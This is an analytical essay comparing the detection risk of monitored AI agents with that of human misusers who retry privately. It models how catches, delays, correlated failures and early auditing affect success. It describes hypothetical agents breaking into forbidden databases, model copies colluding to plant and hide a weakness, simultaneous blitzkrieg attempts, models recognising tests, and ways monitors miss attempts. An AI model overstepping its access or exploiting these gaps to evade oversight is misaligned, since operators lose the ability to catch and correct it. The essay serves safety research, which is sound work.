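# Detection risk from failed attempts: monitored AI agents compared with human misusers who retry in private

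## What separates a private retry from an attempt made under monitoring?

AI models often fail at hard tasks, so getting a rare success usually takes many tries. Detection risk from failed attempts is the risk that one of those failures reveals what was being attempted. It matters in AI safety because people can use AI models to cause harm, and because AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser) can act against the wishes of the people who run them. In either case, a model that fails most of the time may still do damage if it gets enough tries, but the two cases differ in who sees the failures.

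Suppose a man runs a downloaded model on his computer at home and asks it a hundred times for a program that breaks into other people's machines. Ninety-nine of the outputs are useless, and he deletes them. The hundredth works on his test machine, so he keeps it.

Suppose a company has an agent working on its internal software and has denied it access to a database that would make its task much easier. The agent tries a hundred times to get in anyway, using guessed passwords, a credential from an old file, and a server that was left unsecured. A log records every attempt, including the hundredth, which succeeds.

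A human misuser retrying in private and an AI agent working under monitoring could both involve the same model, with the same modest skill at breaking into systems. But the agent's ninety-nine failures are recorded in a file that belongs to the people it is acting against, while the human's ninety-nine failures leave everything as it was. How much this difference matters depends on how useful the record is to those people.

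### Who is trying, and at what

The man is a human misuser, a person who uses an AI model to cause harm and decides which of its outputs to act on. The ninety-nine outputs he discarded are private retries because only he sees them fail.

The agent is misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its operators want, whether or not it has a secret plan. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its models' actions in a set of cybersecurity incidents as misaligned, although the models had kept trying to solve their exercises throughout. The agent at the database might have an aim of its own, or it might only be finishing its assignment with no regard for the lock. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a wider definition from the company's August 2026 risk report, in which misalignment is a property of a model's internal computation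 and need not be observable. The narrower, behavioural definition is more useful for detection through failure, because a model has to do something before it can fail at it.

Misaligned action excludes both deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, makes the same distinction. Misuse is easy to exclude because the harmful aim is the user's. Mistakes are harder to exclude, since an agent that is denied access after typing the wrong server name may leave a log entry that looks exactly like that of an agent testing the access controls.

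An attempt is one try at a harmful or forbidden result. It may take many steps, so forty log entries could record forty attempts or a single long one. A trace is anything an attempt leaves behind that could reveal it, such as a log entry, a transcript of the agent's work or a crashed server. Monitoring means recording what an agent does and having software, another model or a person review it. A company that records everything but reviews nothing is doing very little monitoring.

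### What more tries can repair

An agent that is unreliable at a task has a low chance of success on each attempt, but it may still succeed eventually. Chance affects how language models produce their output, so the same model may get different outcomes when given the same task twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as the degree to which an agent succeeds or fails alike on repeated attempts at one task. A business wants high outcome consistency. Someone who needs a single success at a task the model usually fails is better off with low consistency, because a model that failed the same way every time would still fail on the hundredth attempt.

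How good an agent looks depends on how many successes one needs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten. It scores 100% if one success in eight tries is enough, but 2.2% if all eight tries must succeed. (Both figures come from drawing eight of the ten recorded trials. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row only about 17% of the time.) The first measure fits a misuser who retries in private, because he needs only one good output and his failed attempts don't count against him.

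But the generous standard assumes that all the tries take place. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If operators shut an agent down after its first failure, its chance of any success stays at 1%.

A human misuser has three advantages that let him keep retrying, and a monitored agent may lack any of them. One is that his failures stay hidden, most reliably when he runs the model on his own machine. If he uses a model over the internet, the company that runs it may be watching, and Anthropic (2026) keeps designations for groups it has observed abusing its models.

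A human misuser working in private can also choose which outputs to act on. He can read an output and discard it without affecting anyone. An agent's attempt is usually already an action. For example, by the time a database returns an error, it has already received the agent's request. However, an agent may be able to rehearse, for instance by testing its code on a copy of the system before it touches the real one. The human's choice also helps him only to the extent that he can tell good outputs from bad ones. If he cannot judge an output in private, he has to try it in the world, where other people may see it fail.

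A human misuser working in private can also stop for a month, read a textbook and start again with a better model. An agent's run generally ends when its task does, its operators decide whether there will be another, and the next run may carry no memory of what went wrong in the last one. Anthropic points out that some routes to serious harm require a model to act at the right moment and avoid the wrong ones, when acting would lead to failure and possibly detection.

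A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, which partly offsets the disadvantage of being monitored, because the model as a whole gets far more tries than any single copy. But if the company withdraws the model because of what one copy did, the other copies lose their chances too, including those that had done nothing.

### From a failure to a response

In the scheme Anthropic uses to estimate risk, a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. Those two conditions are enough for a single attempt, but for a series of attempts we also need to know how a failure affects the next one. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay about models that try to escape their developers' control, gives three possible outcomes for an attempt: it succeeds, somebody catches it, or it fails and nobody notices. An unnoticed failure leaves the agent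 in roughly the same position as a human misuser who retries in private, free to try again.

Four things have to happen before a failure costs the agent any of its later tries:

1. The failure leaves a trace.
2. Someone, or some program, reads the trace.
3. The reader recognises it as part of an attempt.
4. Someone acts on that in time.

A catch happens when someone able to respond recognises the attempt for what it is, so it needs the first three links. The response is whatever follows, from ending one run to withdrawing the model. The chain fails if any one link breaks.

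Even a monitored agent's failed attempt may leave no record. Many systems record successful logins but not refused ones, or log commands but not the web pages an agent visits. If the agent fails where nothing is recorded, its failure is as private as a human misuser's.

A monitored attempt can go unread because agents produce a great deal of text, most of it innocent. People read slowly, and paying them to review it all is expensive. A company will usually have software or a second model do the first pass, so whether a person sees the attempt depends on whether that pass flags it.

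Monitoring may not reveal a failed attempt at misuse, because a failure seldom looks like a crime. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access according to the risk they build up over a run, notes that trying another path after a failed request may appear reasonable in isolation. Very often it is reasonable, and good programmers do it routinely. Only the series of attempts looks suspicious, and a reviewer who judges actions one at a time never sees the series. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* observes that an agent that takes a different route each time is harder to audit for compliance, and the same variation would make a pattern of misuse harder to spot.

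An attempt can also be spread over several copies of a model. Redwood Research imagines one copy that slips a weakness into security software, a second that reviews the code and deliberately avoids the tests that would expose it, and a third that uses the weakness to take over a computer. Seeing all three acts would reveal the attack, while the weak code alone would look like an ordinary bug. The plan can also stop partway because a later copy misses its cue or judges the opportunity a bad one. If that copy does not report what it saw, a reviewer may have no conspicuous act to find.

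Safeguards can themselves break the link between failure and detection. Suppose a monitor scores each action for suspiciousness. The system discards any action above a certain score and has the model produce another, but calls in a human auditor only above a much higher score. Redwood Research points out that an attempt can then fail without anyone learning of it. The safeguard has blocked the harmful action but has also given the agent something very close to a private retry.

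Redwood Research requires extreme confidence, probably after a huge investigation, before it counts anything as a catch. A developer might respond to a catch by shutting the model down, or by continuing to use it and running experiments on what it did. A false alarm would make the shutdown a costly mistake and the experiments worthless. A doubtful catch would also be poor evidence to show anyone else. Recognition in the looser sense used here comes sooner and supports smaller responses. For example, an engineer who finds the database log odd could reasonably end that one run on a hunch, but not pull the model from every customer.

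The remaining condition is that the company acts in time. The detection delay is the gap between an attempt and its discovery, measured in hours or in further attempts. If the agent makes its hundred attempts in twenty minutes and the company reviews its logs on Fridays, the log will document a break-in that has already happened. But a written record doesn't fade as a memory does. Redwood Research suggests that after catching a model, developers should run their improved monitors over its past actions to look for earlier failed attempts that went unnoticed. Someone may therefore still discover an agent's unnoticed failure, a risk that is much lower for the man who deleted his files.

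### Two claims that are easy to confuse

From all this people draw a comforting conclusion, and it comes in two strengths.

The strong form of the argument is that someone will catch an unreliable agent before it succeeds. Anthropic argued for something close to this in February 2026, writing that its model Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult for it under the company's monitoring and security. This argument depends heavily on the monitoring and security. In the same document, Anthropic gives an example of a world in which serious sabotage by AI would be very unlikely. Models in that world cannot reliably do complex technical work, and people are also heavily involved in reviewing everything they do. The example does not cover unreliable models that work without that review.

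The company's August 2026 report puts this more bluntly, at least in thezvi's paraphrase: to succeed even once, a model would have to think about the harmful act so much that it would get caught at least once. He is sceptical because developers already detect and tolerate some kinds of misaligned behaviour. He doubts that the dangerous kind would stand out from these, which is a worry about the recognition step in the chain.

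The strong form is false if it means certainty, since an agent with one chance in a hundred can succeed on its first try. If it means "nearly always", the agent must fail several times first, the whole chain must hold for at least one of those failures, and the response must end the series. Ninety-nine failures would make the strong form very safe if the links broke independently, because each failure would then be a separate chance to catch the agent. But if nobody opens the log, all ninety-nine go unread, and the later failures add no risk for the agent.

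The weak form of the claim is that a monitored agent loses more chances by failing than a person who fails in private. This can be true even if agents often get away with failed attempts. The chain from failure to lost chances has to hold only some of the time, and more often than a similar chain holds for people like the man in the flat. The claim would be false if companies read their logs as rarely as anyone reads his deleted files, or if his failures were far less private than he supposes.

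If someone at the company had opened the log after the fiftieth try and shut the agent down, both forms would have held. If they had opened it the morning after the hundredth, the strong form would have failed in this case. The weak form could still have held, because they would have found the break-in through the ninety-nine refused entries and had grounds to withdraw the agent before it tried anything else, whereas nobody would have found the man through his ninety-nine failures.

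## How far does the risk of being caught cut the value of repeated attempts?

Suppose the man with the downloaded model and the agent at the database are equally skilled, so that each try succeeds with probability *s*. Each of the agent's tries also has a probability *c* of being caught and a probability 1 − *s* − *c* of failing unnoticed. Suppose for now that these probabilities stay the same from try to try, that no try affects another, and that the first catch ends the series because the company withdraws the agent's model.

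The man comes away with nothing only if every try fails. For *n* tries the probability of that is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so his chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The agent succeeds on its first try with probability *s*. It can succeed on the second only if the first was an unnoticed failure, which happens with probability (1 − *s* − *c*) × *s*. To succeed on the third it needs two unnoticed failures beforehand, and so on. Adding up all these terms for an unlimited number of tries gives

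*s* / (*s* + *c*).

There is a quicker way to see this. Unnoticed failures leave everything as it was, so we can ignore them. The series ends in either a success or a catch, and the formula is the share of endings that are successes. If *s* is 1% and *c* is 10%, a catch is ten times as likely as a success, and the agent's chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. (Both percentages are invented for illustration.)

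*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, gives the same formula for a developer that withdraws all its systems the first time one is caught. It calls the man's formula naive for deployed AI systems, because developers may see the failures and react.

| Number of tries | Private retries | Monitored, first catch ends the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
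| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 18% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
| 500 | 99% | 9% |

Monitoring of this kind does not affect the first try and makes only a moderate difference over ten. The difference grows after that, because the agent's series lasts nine tries on average while the man can keep trying. An unlimited supply of monitored tries gives the same chance of success as between nine and ten private ones. When *c* is much larger than *s*, it is equivalent to about 1/*c* private tries.

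The agent's eventual chance of success depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*. An agent with a tenth of the skill is no safer if its failures are also a tenth as likely to be detected. Better monitoring lowers this chance, but only to a limit. Doubling *c* to 20% brings it down to about 5%, and getting it down to 1% would require catching every failed attempt.

This gap is familiar in password security. A thief who has copied a website's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on his own computer for as long as he likes, while one using the login page has to send each guess to the site. NIST, the US standards institute, requires services that check passwords to limit failed attempts. Its guidance *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* notes that passwords would have to be considerably longer to withstand offline guessing.

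A limit like that works even if nobody recognises an attack. If software cut an agent off after ten failed tries at the same database, an agent with *s* = 1% would have about a 10% chance of getting in, close to its 9% chance under monitoring with *c* = 10%. But the software would also cut off an honest agent that typed the wrong server name ten times.

### Catches that change little or come too late

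A catch may stop one run and leave the other copies working. If only half of all catches stop every copy, the other half help the company no more than unnoticed failures do. The effective value of *c* is then 5%, and the agent's chance of success rises to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If one catch in ten stops every copy, the agent's chance is 50%.

Detecting a model's failed escape attempts makes a company no safer if it does nothing in response. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* (Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which safeguards catch 99% of a model's attempts to escape and the other 1% succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, a hundred attempts give the model a 63% chance of escaping. A person retrying in private with a 1% chance per attempt has the same odds, because neither loses any later tries by failing.

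Greenblatt and Shlegeris then suppose that each catch helps the company halve the chance that a later attempt succeeds. The total risk is about 2%, because the successive risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to no more than that. Withdrawing the model at the first catch would limit the risk to 1%. So a company that can reliably halve the risk after each catch adds only about one percentage point of risk by keeping the model in use.

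Assuming that each catch halves the remaining risk is optimistic, though. If each catch removed only a tenth of it, the total chance of success over unlimited attempts would be almost 10%. Halving also lowers the total less when catches are rarer. With *s* starting at 1% and *c* at 10%, the agent gets about ten tries for every catch, and its total chance of success is about 18%, twice what it would be if the first catch ended the series.

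A common argument for worrying about AI is that safeguards need to fail only once. Redwood Research replies that the model is in a similar position, since being caught once may take away most of its later chances. The arithmetic supports this reply only if being caught has consequences, because otherwise the model keeps those chances.

Catching an attempt also gives the company information. In the essay's example, a company initially thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is scheming (deliberately working against the safeguards) and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape, so the overall risk is 2.5%. Then someone catches an attempt. The company is now certain that the model is scheming, but an investigation shows that several safeguards would each have stopped it, and the company strengthens them further. It now puts the chance of escape at 2%, so the overall risk is also 2%,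 slightly lower than before.

These numbers are also invented, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris call the story optimistic. An investigation might just as easily show that the model had nearly escaped, in which case they would shut it down. In their example, the model escapes in only 0.5% of simulated tests, but because the tests may be flawed, they put the real chance that a scheming model escapes before it is first caught at about 5%.

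Delay weakens monitoring even if the company always stops the agent after catching it. Suppose the agent gets 50 more tries between being caught and being stopped. It has a 9% chance of succeeding before it is caught. In the other 91% of cases, the 50 extra tries give it a 39% chance of success, so its overall chance is about 45%. Ten extra tries would bring its overall chance to about 18%, roughly the same as if the company ignored half of its catches. An overnight delay might allow one extra try or several hundred, depending on how fast the agent works.

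Many copies acting at once can have the same effect as a delay. *Safety Cases* calls this a blitzkrieg, in which AI systems misbehave together so that developers have no time to tighten controls between attempts. If a hundred copies each made one independent try in the same minute, the company would almost certainly catch at least one of them, but there would still be a 63% chance that another had succeeded. However, the copies would need to agree on when to act, and the messages they used might reveal the plan beforehand.

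### Why copies of one model fail together

So far we have assumed that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. This assumption overstates the human misuser's chance of success much more than the agent's.

Suppose that half of all targets are impossible for the model and the other half have *s* = 2%, so the average is still 1%. Someone who picks a target at random and sticks with it then has a 43% chance of success within 100 private tries, down from 63%, because half the time the target is impossible. The monitored agent's chance is half of 2/(2 + 10), or about 8%, down only slightly from 9%.

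The man loses more because his advantage came from the later tries, which are now less likely to succeed. After 50 failures, the chance that his target is possible at all has dropped from 50% to 27%, and his next try has about a 0.5% chance of success. The agent seldom gets that far. In a more lopsided case, where nine targets in ten are impossible and the tenth has *s* = 10%, the man's chance after 100 tries is 10% and the agent's is 5%. Privacy now only doubles his chances, where before it multiplied them by seven.

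We have good reason to expect this kind of lopsidedness, because two copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and therefore the same knowledge and gaps. Chance can lead them to try different approaches, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested current models on simulated banking jobs, with eight attempts per model at each job. In the 25 jobs that involved a conversation with a simulated employee, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts. It failed all eight attempts at 11 of these jobs and succeeded in all eight at five. If every attempt had independently had a 42.5% chance of success, the model would have had about a 1% chance of failing all eight attempts at a given job, so we would expect that to happen with none of the 25 jobs, or perhaps one.

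The failures could also be identical. In another of Rupawalla's jobs, two different models had to divide $40,000 among three partners, and they got the split wrong in 15 of their 16 attempts. All 15 made the same wrong payments, apparently because they had left out the same $275 debt, so running more copies would have repeated the mistake.

The benefit of retrying fell quickly in a study of programming tasks. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, analysed four runs of a coding agent on each of 500 tasks, with every run starting afresh. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks, and up to four attempts completed 70.0%. If each attempt had had an independent 59.7% chance of success on every task, four attempts would have completed 97%. The second attempt completed about 16% of the tasks that the first had failed, while the fourth completed about 5% of the tasks that the first three had failed.

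Huang explains this as a sorting effect. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, nine in ten of the tasks left after one failed attempt are the ones with a 10% chance. Private misusers also have to pay for their retries. Completions cost about 70 cents each on the first attempt, but the fourth attempt added only a few more, at about $10 each.

The simple formula, 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, still holds for each individual target. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked it on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to get past models' refusals. For each problem or request, the chance of having no success fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over the whole collection fell much more slowly, because a small fraction of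 very hard cases made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attackers got past its refusals on every request within their budget. With no very hard requests to hold down the average, extra tries raised the success rate much faster. So the man's 63% is most accurate when the model he is attacking is weak on every request.

It is hard to tell an impossible target from an unlikely one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, without success. But as Epoch AI points out, a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, would take about 709 tries for an even chance of a solution. A hundred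 failures on such a problem would be quite normal.

A task that one model cannot do may also be easy for its successors, which helps a human misuser who can wait. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same tiers of a revised version of FrontierMath.

Switching to another model of the same generation may help a misuser less than he hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. In Epoch AI's tests, the 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14. If web search makes that much difference, a misuser may gain more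 by supplying a missing fact than by buying access to a second model.

Another way to avoid shared failure is to change targets. If the man tries a hundred different targets once each, the tries are independent, with an average success rate of 1%, and his chance of succeeding at least once returns to 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for tries with unequal chances, which is one minus the product of each try's chance of failing. It also reports that a few of the most susceptible cases often account for much of the risk. A criminal who will settle for any victim can look for those cases. An agent usually has access only to the systems its job involves, though in a large company there may be many of them.

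Monitoring can also be uneven, which helps the agent. Suppose nobody reads the logs in half of all deployments, and *c* is 20% in the other half. The average *c* is still 10%, but the agent's chance of success over 100 tries is 34% instead of 9%, because in the unmonitored half it does as well as a human who retries in private. A company that relies on its average catch rate may therefore greatly underestimate its risk if the catches all come from the same few well-run teams.

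### What a failed try can teach

A failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed. For example, an error message may reveal that the username was right and only the password was wrong. *Safety Cases* raises this as an objection to its own formula, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work. The guide suggests that developers allow for this by giving a system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

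Suppose each failure adds a tenth of a percentage point to *s*, raising it from 1% on the first try to about 11% on the hundredth. The man is then almost certain to succeed within 100 tries. The agent's chance rises only from 9% to about 15%, because it is usually caught before it has learned much. An agent might gain more by learning which actions nobody checks. If that cut *c* from 10% to 5%, its chance would be about 17% even if *s* stayed at 1%.

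Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that agents so far seem to gain only modestly from remembering their own failures. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair 75 bugs in Python programs. About 60% of first attempts worked. When the researchers reran the failed ones without any record of the failure, 30% of the retries worked. When they gave the model a record of what had gone wrong, such as a transcript or a lesson it had written for itself, the success rate was 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

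The same experiment is further evidence that retries of the same attempt tend to fail together. The researchers retried each of 181 failed attempts five times, once with no record of the failure and four times with different records of it. All five retries failed in 63 cases and all five succeeded in 17. Whether a retry succeeded depended much more on which failed attempt was being retried than on which record, if any, the model was given.

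*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the small gains. Agents retried a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, with or without a memory of their failed attempt, and the memory did not raise the completion rate. *LongPuzzleBench* also examined 24 of the agents' summaries of what had gone wrong. Fifteen recommended continuing with the failed plan or testing it again, and none proposed a different one.

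We can't tell from these results how well an agent would learn to get past a company's safeguards. Solving a puzzle may require a whole new plan, while getting into a database may depend on a single fact, such as which server someone left unsecured. An agent that happened to find such a fact could raise *s* from 1% to nearly 100%.

Keeping partial progress may be worth more than any lesson from a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that must pass *k* milestones, each with probability *p*, and has *B* attempts. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is approximately *Bpᵏ* when the risk is small. If it keeps its progress, the chance is approximately (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!, which grows much faster as *B* increases.

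Suppose someone attempts a break-in with three steps, each with a 10% chance of working. If they had to start over after every failure, each attempt would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and 100 attempts would give them about a 10% chance. If they could keep each completed step and retry only the next one, 100 tries in total would almost certainly be enough.

If an agent keeps its progress after a failure and runs a 10% risk of being caught on each try, it has an even chance of passing each step before someone catches it. Its chance of passing all three steps is 12.5%. If it has to start over after every failure, that chance falls to about 1%. Ending an agent's run and wiping its workspace could therefore make it much less likely to succeed, even if nobody realises that the run included an attempt.

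### Frequent attempts and early testing

The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is that at least one happens while people are watching closely. In an example from Redwood Research, a model makes 1,000 attempts over the whole period of its use, and the developer carefully checks everything it does in the first 0.25% of that use. Each attempt has a 99.75% chance of falling outside the checked part. The chance that all 1,000 do is about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that the checked part includes at least one.

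The essay attaches two conditions to that figure. The model must be unable to tell early use from later use, since otherwise it could wait, and the reviewers must recognise an attempt when they see it. If they recognise only one in ten of the attempts they look at, their chance of catching any in the early period drops from 92% to 22%.

Carefully checking even 0.25% of use may also take a huge amount of work. Suppose a company's agents carry out a billion tasks and attempt something forbidden in one task per million. They would make 1,000 attempts, as in the example, but the first 0.25% of use would be 2.5 million tasks, containing two or three attempts on average. A test of 1,000 tasks before release would have only a 0.1% chance of including an attempt. Jones and colleagues warn about this difference in scale, since developers typically test models on hundreds or thousands of queries before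 releasing them to answer billions.

They also offer a partial remedy. A harmful answer may have a small but measurable probability even when it never appears in a test, and they use the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk at a larger scale. In their misuse tests, predictions for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A developer can thus learn something about rare successes before one occurs, at least if the test queries resemble the later ones.

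This kind of reasoning is weaker when a model can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a naive calculation in which a misaligned model would misbehave on a random 1% of inputs and the developer starts with even odds that its model is misaligned. After about a thousand tests without misbehaviour, the odds of misalignment would be below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also pass all thousand, so the developer would learn very little from the results.

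Redwood Research expects models to be reasonably good at telling testing from real use unless developers work hard to prevent it. In early versions of the banking tests, Rupawalla saw signs that agents suspected they were being tested. One agent described an email as "likely planted", and a Gemini model split one payment into two because it reasoned that an evaluator would be looking for two. Both were adjusting to a test they believed they were in, though neither was hiding anything harmful.

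Checking a model at the start of deployment is more reliable than testing it beforehand, because the tasks are real and look real. But the mix of tasks is likely to change over time, which could give the model some idea of how far into deployment it is.

An agent could also reduce the risk of early discovery by making fewer attempts, but this would lower its chance of success. With a hundred attempts spread over the whole period, the chance that at least one falls in the first 0.25% is 22%, and with ten it is 2.5%. But ten attempts at *s* = 1% have only a 10% chance of producing a success, or 6% if each also carries a 10% risk of being caught. This trade-off exists whether or not an agent would weigh its chances this way.

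## How private are a human misuser's failures?

The man with the downloaded model faces almost no risk of detection while he works at home, but harmful projects seldom stay there. If he wants a stronger model than he can download, he has to send his requests through the servers of the company that runs it. He also has to act on a real target to hurt anyone, and the target may notice.

### On his own computer

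An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. Once a misuser has downloaded the files, the model runs entirely on his own computer, and neither his requests nor its answers leave that computer. The developer doesn't see them and has no account to close. If the misuser deletes a bad output, a forensic examiner might still recover it from the disk, but the police would first need a reason to seize the disk.

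A misuser who runs an open-weight model also meets fewer refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks. The article points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have the weights. For the same reason, no lab can withdraw the model.

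A human misuser working at home can still leave records with others. The largest open-weight models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so he may have to rent a server from a company that knows who paid for it, though such companies don't normally read what their customers run. If he lets the model search the web, the sites it visits may record the visits. Neither record would reveal much to someone who wasn't already looking for him.

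The main drawback of privacy is a weaker model. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

The lag between open-weight and closed models may be somewhat longer in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous skills, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models were about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

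A lag of this size need not hinder the man much if he can retry freely. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time with the older model he runs at home and 2% of the time with a better one online, but each online try also carries a 2% risk of a ban that ends his attempts. His overall chance of success cannot pass 50% online, however often he tries, but it passes 50% on the 69th try at home. If the older model cannot do the task at all, though, retrying in private doesn't help, and he has to go online or wait for the next model he can run at home.

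### On a company's servers

Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT sends every request to the company that runs the model, so their failures end up in someone else's records, much as the agent's do. Software called a classifier scores the requests and can block them. Staff investigate accounts that the software or an outsider has flagged, and may warn the user, suspend the account or close it.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of dangerous misuse because they include people who broke the terms of service in other ways or connected from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and because one group can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a more relevant figure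 of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, though it counts only the cases with enough detail to study.

Some of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 of them, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about one appeal in ten. A company that bans this many users probably acts on much weaker evidence than Redwood Research would want before calling something a catch. It can do so because a wrong ban loses it one customer, while wrongly withdrawing a model would affect all of its customers.

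A single failed request can give a user away. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The application named a military research institute, which prompted an investigation that found a platform giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm. The platform had used a service that keeps no record of its exchanges, which greatly limited later review, but the classifier could still check requests as they arrived.

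In other cases the company can read everything a user writes and still not know whether the work is harmful. Two researchers in the same report used Claude for work on venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as weapons. The classifier let most of it through. Anthropic banned their accounts because the researchers were connecting from unsupported regions.

AI companies also depend on outsiders to notice misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In both cases, the misuser's work had reached other people before the AI company acted.

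Misusers sometimes expose themselves through work that is harmless in itself. In October 2026 OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts behind covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI seldom saw them produce campaign material, but the reports described the campaign. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced bans on another cluster that was promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel.

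A company may also fail to check its own traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which roughly 50,000 people could access. If Anthropic kept the exchanges, it could still search them for misuse, unlike requests that never left someone's home.

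### How Anthropic noticed an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and traced it to a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, says the group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

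The operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The pace was also unusual. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's shorter account of the campaign originally gave the rate as thousands per second and had to correct it.)

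Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the detection delay is unknown. Some of the break-ins succeeded before it was detected, and Claude had tracked individual operations over several days. The investigation then took ten more days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began building systems to spot such attacks earlier.

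The group's retries were therefore far from private. But, as with the series of refused database entries, someone had to recognize that the individual requests were parts of one attempt, and by the time Anthropic did, the group had already got what it wanted from some victims. We also can't tell how much the failures contributed to detection, because the group was caught through its persistence, and a persistent attacker makes many successful requests as well as failed ones.

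Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Any failed attempts the operators made with another company's model, or with one on their own machines, would not appear in Anthropic's records.

### Coming back after a ban

A ban usually closes an account, and the person who used it can open another. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the networks it relied on, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. He also modified it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

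OpenAI has had the same experience over a longer period. Its *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a new round of bans against a Russian influence operation that the company first reported a year earlier. The operators also used other companies' tools to make videos.

Groups with more money can prepare for bans. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them, a practice known as distillation. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

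Another laboratory described in Anthropic's report sent more than twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few methods that had worked. Anthropic had records of every failure, but the laboratory still benefited from retrying almost as much as if the failures had been private.

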